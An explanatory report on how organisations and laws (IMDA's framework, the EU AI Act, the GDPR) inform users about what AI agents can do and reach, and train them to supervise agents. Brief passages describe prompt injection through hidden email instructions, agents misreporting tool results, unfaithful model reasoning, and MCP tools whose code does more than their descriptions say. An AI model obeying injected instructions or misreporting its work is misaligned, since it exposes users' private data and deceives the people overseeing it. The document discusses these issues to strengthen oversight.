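# Telling users what AI agents do and can reach, and training people to supervise them

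## What agents do for users, and why users must be informed and trained

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps toward a goal that a person has set. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can search a mailbox, compare flights, pay for a ticket and write to the hotel, and it chooses most of those steps itself. People now use agents to write code, answer customers, screen job applicants and do routine office tasks. These end users (as distinct from the developers who build an agent and the organisations that deploy it) often do not know what the agent can access or what it has recently done.

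Someone is still responsible for the result of an agent's work. Supervision, which laws and guidelines usually call human oversight, means watching and checking that work, correcting it, and stopping the agent if necessary. Three practices support supervision: telling users what the agent does and what data it can read, training them to supervise it, and maintaining their ability to do the agent's work themselves.

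### The parts of an agent

Suppose a traveller gives an agent access to her mail, calendar and payment card, and asks it to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon. A large language model interprets the request and plans the steps. Instructions, mostly from the developer and often not visible to the traveller, set the model's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier sessions, such as her passport number or her dislike of early flights. Tools are functions the model can call to act on other systems, such as one that searches the mailbox, one that queries an airline and one that charges the card. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists these parts along with safety components such as access controls and logging.

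Engineers often call the software around the model the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and produces effects outside itself. The harness can record each tool call and its result in an action log. The model can also write its own account of the work, the agent's summary, which is not guaranteed to match the log.

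Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result, and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, which nobody mentioned when the task began. A notice at the start can therefore describe an agent's abilities but cannot list the actions it will take.

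### Range of actions and autonomy

An agent's range of actions is easily confused with its autonomy. Its range is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, while its autonomy is the extent to which it works without the user's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background, unsupervised. It has a tiny range but high autonomy. A travel-booking agent that can send mail, make payments and cancel bookings, but asks before every step, has a wide range but low autonomy.

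An agent's range depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. Reading alone matters, because data access covers every file, message, account and stored memory the agent can read, whether or not a task needs it. A mailbox that contains a hotel confirmation probably also contains letters from a doctor. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Users learn very little from a list of such an agent's tools, since the list may have one entry, "browser", while the agent can do nearly everything the user could do at the same machine.

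Whether an agent's actions can be undone matters as much as how many it can take. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes a user can fix by rescheduling, with one that emails people outside the organisation. In the Lisbon case, holding a seat differs in the same way from buying a non-refundable ticket.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from the model's capability, since a developer can take one model with one set of tools and build it to consult the user constantly or never. Developers can therefore also change the level of autonomy in a product people already use. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would by default have an automated check review actions instead of asking users to approve each one. This changes what users who learned to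 supervise the earlier version have to do.

### Levels of human involvement

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA borrows the scheme and reduces it to four levels.

At the lowest level, *the agent proposes and the person acts*. The agent finds flights, and the traveller chooses and pays for one. In the original scheme, she also does the planning, and the agent helps only when she asks or accepts a suggestion. In the Singaporean version, she reviews and approves every action. She needs to understand the task well enough to judge, for instance, whether forty minutes is long enough to change planes in Madrid. She also needs to know what the agent can read, but its permissions to act hardly matter at this level. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes expert work and for people who are still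 building a skill.

When *the two collaborate*, both plan and both do part of the work. Feng and colleagues illustrate all their levels with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At this level, the user edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading and summarising, and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. To divide work this way, the user has to know what the agent does well and badly, and what it is currently doing. The user must also be able to take over halfway, which the traveller can do only if she still knows how to book a trip. In the consultant role, which Singapore's version does not list separately, the agent leads, and the user can comment, pause it and request changes but cannot take over.

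In the next arrangement, *the agent acts and the person approves*. The agent runs on its own and sends a permission request only when it gets stuck or reaches a critical step, such as a payment above a set amount. The user needs to know which actions trigger a request and, more easily forgotten, which do not. A good answer to "Pay €412 to the airline?" depends on whether the dates are right, whether the fare is refundable, and whether the agent discarded a better flight several steps earlier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while also keeping track of the plan, the agent's current state and its earlier actions. They doubt that current interfaces give approvers enough support to do this.

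People pay less attention to approval requests when they must approve many of them and nearly all are harmless. This is called approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The rate alone does not prove this, because most of the commands were probably safe.

At the top level, *the agent acts and the person observes*. In Feng and colleagues' strict version, the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot steer the agent. The traveller comes back from lunch to a booked trip and three emails sent in her name. She needs to know where the log is, how to recognise a wrong entry in it, how to stop the agent and which of its actions she can still reverse. Feng and colleagues think the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions for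 closed test environments and for material so complex that a person's interventions would add errors.

So the user does less at each level, but the remaining work is harder to do well. Psychologists who study industrial automation have known about this pattern for more than forty years.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

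Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. But operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

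Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People remember what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is no substitute, because students have no framework for the material and forget most of it. Operators also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build, so someone called in by an alarm doesn't have one. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.

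A company cannot rely on an operator just to watch the computer and call for help. Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check whether the computer decides correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than they can. At most, they can judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

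She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, though people usually expect better automation to need less. Operators of these systems no longer get practice from their ordinary work. She suggested that they take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or use simulators where that was impossible.

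Bainbridge's point about speed applies only in some cases to an agent that handles mail and travel. A pilot cannot pause the aircraft, but a traveller can usually pause a booking, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The rest of her argument applies rather well, and in one respect agents are worse than a chemical plant. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an email to the wrong Maria looks just like one to the right Maria, and no alarm alerts the user.

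Automated checks do not remove the difficulty either. In Anthropic's own test, the check in Claude Code caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did, which is a good reason to use it. But if it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to supervise the most troubled sessions, possibly after approving nothing all day, which resembles the problem Bainbridge described.

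Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that supervising agents itself wears down the abilities that supervision needs. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. That is a fair reply about the burden on users, but their case for lasting harm is weaker. They infer the effect on people who supervise agents more than they measure it, drawing on older automation research, self-reports and early studies of people using AI.

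Besides fatigue, supervisors can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's bad advice over their correct judgement. The traveller makes an error of commission if she remembers that the conference opens on the 12th but accepts the agent's date of the 14th.

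*Deskilling* is losing a skill through disuse, as with Bainbridge's operator who has only watched for years. *Never-skilling* is never acquiring a skill because automation did the work through which people learn it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026), written about junior doctors, compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. The two need different remedies because practice can refresh a lost skill, but someone who never had the skill must learn it from the beginning.

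### Why each practice needs the others

Telling users what an agent did helps little if they cannot judge the information. An action log may show that the agent bought the cheapest fare class, but a traveller who does not know that such fares often forbid changes will not see the problem. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software from a plain description but lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is robust. More explanation may not help them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can lead users to trust an agent more than it deserves.

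Training also fails when users can't see the evidence. A course can teach users that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, and that they should compare the agent's summary with the log, but they can't do this if the screen shows only "Your trip is booked". If Bainbridge is right that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, users who never see how their approvals turned out will also gradually lose what they learned, because they get no feedback.

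Both depend on knowing the underlying work. People told to check the important claims cannot tell which ones those are unless they know the field, whether that is travel, accounting or medicine. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to supply intelligence in situations the procedures do not cover. Keeping up skills also depends on knowing what the agent does, because people who do not know which parts of a job it has taken over cannot tell which skills they have stopped practising.

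The weakness may be hard to see for now. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Many people who supervise agents today also learned their work by doing it themselves. The same notice or training course that works for them could fail for their successors.

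## What laws and official guidance ask organisations to tell and teach users

Singapore has published detailed guidance on what users of AI agents should know, but no organisation has to follow it. The European Union has binding rules, but it wrote them for AI systems in general and has postponed several of the most relevant ones until at least December 2027. European data protection law already applies to agents, although regulators are still working out what it requires in their case.

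### Singapore's two kinds of user

IMDA published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. One of its four parts covers end users, and IMDA groups them by whom the agent works for.

Some users *interact with an agent* that acts for an organisation. A customer who asks a shop's agent for a refund is one example, and so is an employee who asks the personnel department's agent about leave. IMDA asks organisations to tell these users:

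- that they are dealing with an agent, in the interface itself and not only in separate documentation
- which actions and decisions the organisation has authorised the agent to take
- how the agent collects, stores and uses their data, with a request for consent where necessary
- what they are responsible for themselves, such as double-checking the information the agent gives them
- which person to contact if the agent malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

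Version 1.5 added the detail about the interface. Both versions also suggest that organisations let users set their own approval thresholds, such as a purchase amount above which the agent must ask first.

Other users *build an agent into their own work*, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. The agent acts on their behalf, so they are its supervisors. IMDA asks organisations to give these users the same information and also train them. They should learn which tasks suit an agent, when not to use one (for example, with confidential data), how to write instructions and what the agent can do. To supervise it, they need to know how agents commonly fail, such as by inventing facts or getting stuck in a loop after an error. IMDA also recommends refresher courses, and version 1.5 adds a way for users to report the mistakes they correct. Users also need enough practice at the underlying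 work to keep their basic skills.

The traveller who has an agent book her trip to Lisbon fits neither group. She has to supervise the agent because it acts for her, but she has no employer to train her. IMDA discusses personal assistants in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps such as Telegram, but its training advice there is still for organisations and their employees.

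### What version 1.5 added on skills and reviewers

IMDA uses the word "tradecraft" for the basic working knowledge of a job. In the first version of its guidance, it warned that agents would take over the entry-level tasks through which new staff learn. It asked employers to identify the core capabilities of each job and provide enough training and work experience for people to retain them. Version 1.5 adds that losing tradecraft is a business continuity risk, because staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand if an agent fails or becomes unavailable.

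The risk of suddenly losing an agent gives companies a more immediate reason to keep people in practice than the gradual loss of a skill, which is easy to ignore. Many companies already plan for power cuts and software failures, and they could plan for the loss of an agent in the same way. A company could, for example, switch off its invoicing agent for a morning and see whether anyone can still pay the suppliers. IMDA does not say how much practice people need or how often they need it.

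IMDA's evidence is also weak. Its footnote on skill degradation cites *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support staff by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They found that AI assistance helped less experienced workers most, and saw signs that it helped people learn. The concern about tradecraft may still be right, but this study is not good evidence for it.

IMDA also added guidance on monitoring the people who approve an agent's actions. In version 1.0, it told organisations to audit human oversight regularly but did not say what to measure. It now suggests two indicators. The first is the *override rate*, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean that they approve everything without thinking. The second is *response time*. Short times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers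 whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

These numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If one in every hundred of an agent's proposals is wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only 1% of them, and would have about a 13% chance of seeing no errors in 200 proposals (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). In that case, the reviewer's override rate would be zero, the same as that of someone who approved all 200 unread. So the rate means little unless the company has a separate estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

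Very short response times are more informative than long ones, since nobody can read a two-page contract in three seconds, while a long delay may only mean that the reviewer was in a meeting. Looking for unusual reviewers could backfire in a team that approves nearly everything, because the person who reads the requests would be the outlier.

As well as using these indicators, IMDA tells organisations to make sure reviewers know the field and to train them to recognise an agent's typical mistakes. X0PA, a recruitment software company, teaches users that its agents can misinterpret unusual career paths. Tencent matches approval requirements to the risk of each action so that its programmers have to give fewer approvals.

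### Workday's notices and factsheets

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, contributed a case study on what to tell users. It uses agents in its own personnel department, including one that helps screen and evaluate job candidates and another that schedules interviews and events. When someone uses one of these agents, for example in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the interface shows a notice that the tool runs on AI and supports a limited range of actions.

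Workday also gives users a factsheet that lists what an agent can and cannot do. The agent can compare candidates with the job requirements, summarise their profiles, send reminders and collect feedback after interviews. It cannot make decisions about hiring, promotion or succession, or initiate changes to a worker's records. When an agent makes a recommendation in a sensitive process, it gives the reasons, including the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties.

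The list of things an agent cannot do is probably the most useful part, because users cannot easily discover those limits by trying the agent out, as they can with its abilities. For example, a recruiter who knows that the agent does not decide whom to hire also knows that a person still has to make that decision.

Recruiters should check the agent's explanations, because IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Workday gives no evidence that people read the factsheets or make better decisions because of them. It also describes no equivalent notice for candidates, who have the most to lose if the agent is wrong.

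### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice by legislators, who wanted to avoid updating the law for every new design. Legally, an agent is an AI system, and the rules that apply depend on what it does and whose rights it affects. A customer service agent usually falls under the Act's transparency rules. Agents used for recruitment or to assess creditworthiness are *high-risk*, the Act's category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that books holidays or files receipts would not normally be high-risk, so most of the Act's rules on information and oversight would not normally apply to it.

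The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it in the course of their work. A company that buys a recruitment agent is a deployer, but the traveller is not, because the Act excludes personal use.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It weakened the duty on AI literacy. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not reword the articles on information to deployers, human oversight and deployers' duties. As of December 2026, the duties that matter most to users are as follows.

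| Article | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support AI literacy among their staff | Binding since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| 50(1) | Providers ensure that people know they are dealing with AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| 13 | Providers give deployers instructions for high-risk systems | Postponed |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Postponed |
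| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems appoint competent overseers and inform workers and others affected | Postponed |

The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

**AI literacy.** The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. AI literacy means the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Under the new wording, companies must "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union says it made the change because of the cost of compliance,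 particularly for smaller companies.

The duty is still binding, and a company that gives its staff an agent with no guidance would presumably breach it. The practical change may be smaller than it looks, since the old duty was only to make a best effort. But without the word "sufficient", an authority will find it harder to show that a company's training was too poor. A short video about AI in general might now be enough, although companies must still take into account what their staff know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples, which may settle how much companies need to do.

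**Disclosure of AI.** Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The law firm Covington explains that this must be clear no later than the first interaction. On 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of guidelines on this article and planned to adopt them formally once it had all the translations. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, reports that the guidelines list AI agents, chatbots and voice assistants among the systems covered.

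This duty helps a shop's customer more than it helps the traveller. Pinsent Masons points out that it does not apply where the use of AI is obvious, and the traveller knows that her booking agent is AI. Where the duty does apply, a provider need only disclose that the system is artificial. The provider need not list the agent's tools, the data it can read or the actions it may take without asking. The duty may matter more to a hotel clerk who receives an email from the traveller's agent, though AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the system must communicate directly with a person, and an email sent in the traveller's name may not count.

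**Information for deployers.** Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, the human oversight arrangements, and how to collect and interpret its logs. These instructions go to the company that deploys the system, so a recruiter using the system depends on her employer to pass on the parts she needs.

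Static instructions also suit agents less well than ordinary software. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company could also use this inventory to write an accurate notice for users.

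Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers should also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically names.

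Legislators seem to have had in mind systems that produce a score or recommendation, which a person can disregard. Agents make this harder because they can act on their own recommendations. A recruiter who disagrees with an agent's ranking of candidates cannot take back the rejection letters it has already sent. For irreversible actions like these, effective oversight probably requires the agent to ask for approval first.

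**Deployers' duties.** Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to requiring training for supervisors. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. A candidate screened by a recruitment agent would therefore receive a kind of notice that Workday's account does not mention.

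Some agents may be exempt from these rules for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers update agents often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model, for example, would count as a significant change.

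### What data protection authorities have said

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers agents that handle personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the *controller*, must tell people who it is, what it uses their data for, how long it will keep the data and who receives it. It must also use no more data than the purpose requires. These duties go further on data access than anything in the AI Act that currently applies to ordinary agents.

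Such a notice is difficult to write for a system that chooses its own steps. In July, the French authority, CNIL (2026), published a note on agents with CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology. They write that agents weaken users' control over where their personal data goes, because agents carry out many tasks in succession and can connect to one another. They also note that the AI Act contains no specific rules for agents, and they consider the GDPR's principles essential even though agents strain them.

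The policy newsletter DPA reports that the French note identifies persistent memory and access to outside data sources as particular difficulties. The traveller's agent might store her passport number from the Lisbon trip and use it six months later to fill in an insurance form. A notice that mentioned only travel bookings would not have prepared her for this. But she would learn almost nothing from a notice broad enough to cover every later use, and such a notice would fit badly with the GDPR's requirement that controllers specify their purposes.

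*Agent-Based Artificial Intelligence from a Data Protection Perspective* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, introduces the issues specific to agents for organisations that use them to process personal data. It does not assess whether any particular use is lawful. The law firm ECIJA's *AI agents and the processing of personal data* (2026) highlights memory, autonomy, external providers and impact assessments among the challenges. Users would also want to know about the first three: what the agent remembers, what it does without asking and which other companies receive their data.

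The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been more tentative. It published a report on agents in January 2026 but stated that the report was not guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO used four scenarios to explore how agents might develop over the next two to five years. It plans to hold workshops with industry and update its guidance on automated decisions. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, expects people to have personal agents that pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. In Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*, he calls on developers and organisations that adopt agents to build in transparency from the start.

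These documents create no new legal duties, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce data protection law and will probably judge companies' notices along similar lines. The documents leave at least one problem unresolved, because the traveller's mailbox also contains other people's data. Her doctor and friends have not agreed to let an agent read their messages, and they may never learn that it did. The GDPR does not apply to her purely personal activities, so any duty to inform these people would fall on the company that runs the agent, which may not know who they are.

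### Whether users get responsibility without the means to exercise it

Critics could object that these texts make users responsible for agents without giving them the means to meet that responsibility. IMDA calls its chapter on users "Enable end-user responsibility", and its example of a user's responsibility is to double-check all the information the agent provides. But if a shop's agent tells a customer that her warranty has expired, she cannot look in the shop's database. The agent is not much use to her if she must verify everything herself, yet if she doesn't, the shop can blame her for ignoring the notice to double-check.

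Employees have better access to information, but they may still have to approve actions without the time or expertise to judge them. EU law currently gives them little protection against this. Article 4 of the AI Act does not guarantee them any particular level of skill, and until December 2027 a company can use a recruitment agent without meeting the Act's requirement for a trained overseer with real authority.

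Defenders of the laws and guidance can reply that organisations carry most of the duties. IMDA says that the organisations and people who deploy agents remain accountable for what those agents do, and that users should receive enough information to hold the organisation accountable. It tells organisations to name a human contact and to check that reviewers have the right expertise. For riskier actions, it recommends limits built into the software, which work even when nobody is paying attention. Under the AI Act, providers must build in the means to intervene, and a deployer cannot satisfy Article 26 by appointing an overseer in name only. Under the GDPR, a controller keeps its duties even if it tells users to be careful.

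This is a good answer to the charge that the texts are unfair in principle, but it is much less convincing about what users can insist on now. As of December 2026, people in the EU have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and to know how a company uses their data. They cannot yet use the AI Act to demand that the person supervising an AI recruitment agent be competent, and Singapore's framework gives users no legal claim.

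Telling users to double-check everything is also poor advice, even when an organisation meets its other duties. It would be more reasonable to ask them to check specific things they can see and understand, such as the names and dates on a booking, and to leave the organisation responsible for the rest.

Private users of personal agents have the weakest legal protection. The traveller is not anyone's employee, so Article 4 does not entitle her to training. Her agent is probably not high-risk, so the postponed articles will not help her either. Beyond what data protection and general consumer law require, the developer decides what to show her about her agent.

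## Telling users beforehand what an agent can do and what data it can reach

How an agent gets its access determines what a developer can usefully tell the traveller before it starts. The agent may hold a permission for her mail account, call tools that other companies run, operate a browser in which she is logged in, or use information it stored about her in earlier sessions. Many agents combine several of these, and the user sees something different with each.

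### Account permissions

When the traveller connects her mailbox, her mail provider will probably ask for her consent through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account on another service without learning the password. The agent's developer requests one or more *scopes*, each covering a group of operations, and the provider shows her a short description of each. If she agrees, the provider gives the agent a digital token that works until it expires or she revokes it.

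Google publishes the descriptions of Gmail's permission scopes. They include "View your email messages and settings" and "Send email on your behalf". The broadest is "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". The wording is plain enough, but it describes what an agent is allowed to do with the account, not what the agent is for. The scope for managing drafts also allows sending, so a user sees the same description whether the agent only drafts replies or sends them too. The scope for viewing email covers the whole mailbox.

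Narrower scopes would help only up to a point. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that the problem is inherent in scopes, which cover types of operation, such as sending email, while a task also determines what to send and to whom. Even a spending limit of $500 per transaction would let the traveller's agent buy the wrong ticket for $499. The paper proposes authorising only the operations that a particular task implies. But "book my trip to Lisbon" specifies very little, so some software would have to work out the details and could get them wrong.

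Consent screens are also designed for a user who is present and one application connecting to one service. Agents often act long after the user has left, and they call several services in a single task. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authorisation back to the person who gave it. The traveller sees the name of the app she connected, but may not see the names of the other services that handle her data.

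### Connectors and tool servers

Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an agent, and apps often call a ready-made link to one a "connector". For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of accepted inputs. The model chooses tools by reading this information and cannot see the code behind them.

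The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". This is a demanding standard, and the protocol cannot enforce it. The specification's page on tools leaves the interface to each application, but recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. A server's list of tools can also change over time. The server can notify the application, but the application's developer decides whether to tell the user.

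Servers can attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, apps should assume the worst on all four. In March 2026, maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that no app yet showed these hints to users in approval prompts. Apps that show them would have to be careful, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. No hint covers private data either, so a server can truthfully give the safest hints to a tool that reads bank statements.

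A list of tools also leaves out what they can do in combination. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or web page, so an attacker could send the traveller an email with hidden instructions that make her agent forward her private mail. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

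Some tool descriptions are wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They used one prompt to check whether the two matched, another to check whether they differed, and a third to settle disagreements between the two answers. On a test set of 400 real tools, 96% of the mismatches this method reported were genuine, and it found 97% of those present.

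They found mismatches in 9.93% of all tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11% of the tools had no description. Most often, the description included something the code did not do, but about a quarter of the mismatches were mainly undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file, but it uploaded the file to an outside company. Another was described as asking for the user's explicit approval before placing a financial order, but it placed the order without asking.

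These figures count servers, not users, so they don't show how likely a particular person is to encounter a misleading tool. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. Still, a developer who copies tool descriptions into a notice without checking them may tell users something false.

### Browsers and desktops

An agent that operates the user's own browser can use any site where she is already logged in, without a separate permission for each service. She can see what it does if she watches the screen, but before it starts, she may see no list of the accounts it can reach.

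She may also not realise that the agent takes screenshots. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the interfaces of 22 agentic systems. It reports that ChatGPT agent takes regular screenshots as it works, but stops taking them in "watch mode", in which the user must supervise it directly on sensitive sites such as a bank or email client. A notice for such an agent should therefore mention the screenshots, and should not suggest that watch mode will turn on for every sensitive page.

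Some agents work in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Many interfaces show users that the sandbox exists, but Feng, Kim and colleagues found that few show whether it is still working, for example whether any activity has leaked out of it.

### Stored memory

Memory is the hardest kind of access to notice, because an agent can build it up without asking for anything. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the source code of twelve open-source projects, including four AI companions and four assistants. They found that code, prompts and default settings determine what an agent records about a person, and that users can't see any of this in conversation. Some systems also update their records while the user is away.

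The records can include the model's guesses. Feng, Xiao and Shen found guesses more often in companions, which store interpretations of the user and the relationship, than in assistants, which mostly use memory to continue tasks. They did not run the software, so their findings describe only what the projects are set up to do. The difference between a guess and what the user said matters for ordinary assistants too. A traveller might have said she "prefers early flights", or the model might have inferred it because she once took a cheap flight at six in the morning.

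Feng, Kim and colleagues propose that regulators could require agent memory that users can read, correct, add to and delete from. They also want developers to put these controls where people will find them, and suggest that rules could keep the number of clicks to a minimum. For the traveller, a good memory page would also show where each entry came from, when the agent stored it, and whether she said it or the model inferred it.

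A disclosure should not hide the limits of editing memory. If she deletes her passport number from memory but leaves the agent connected to her mailbox, it can find the number again in an old booking. To prevent this, she also has to reduce its data access. Deletion also has to remove the entry from what the model receives. If the software only instructs the model to ignore the entry, the deletion works only when the model follows that instruction.

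### Naming consequences instead of permissions

Developers write permission and tool names for other developers. A tool called "update_event" sounds harmless, but if the event has twelve guests, using it may send twelve emails. "Read-only" is reassuring to someone worried about losing files, but it doesn't indicate who will see her bank balance. These names describe operations inside a computer system, and most users want to know how those operations could affect their money, files and privacy, and the people they know.

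Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, groups actions by four consequences instead: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The categories are based on what the tool does, how sensitive the data is, and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. One category can cover tools from many services, so users don't have to learn new terms for each service.

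Four categories cannot cover everything. For example, an agent that overwrites the formulas in a budget spreadsheet has not clearly spent, sent or deleted anything, and the spreadsheet may not be private. Yan chose a small set to keep the interface simple, but a developer could add "change your files" without making a notice much longer.

Someone also has to decide which categories apply to each tool, and an agent may gain new tools at any time. Yan tested whether a language model could choose the categories from a tool's name, description and list of inputs. Three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

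The model's action labels exactly matched the human labels for 69.0% of these 100 unseen tools. It got the main action right for 90.0%, though it might have missed or added a secondary action. It matched the human judgement of data sensitivity for 77.8%, and of whether a tool's effects reached beyond the user for 86.9%.

Yan also compared simpler methods on all 120 tools. One sorted tools into broad levels of the kind OAuth uses (read, write and admin) and then expanded each level into actions. It gave an exact match for only 16.7% of tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. The model's score is slightly inflated because it includes the 20 tools used to refine its instructions. The comparison shows how much information about consequences the broad levels discard, though it does not measure what people understand from a permission name.

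### What a wrong label does to a disclosure

If the model adds a label that does not apply, the notice warns about something that cannot happen. The user worries unnecessarily and may take later warnings less seriously. A missing label is worse, because the notice implies that the agent cannot do something it can, and the user has no reason to look for it.

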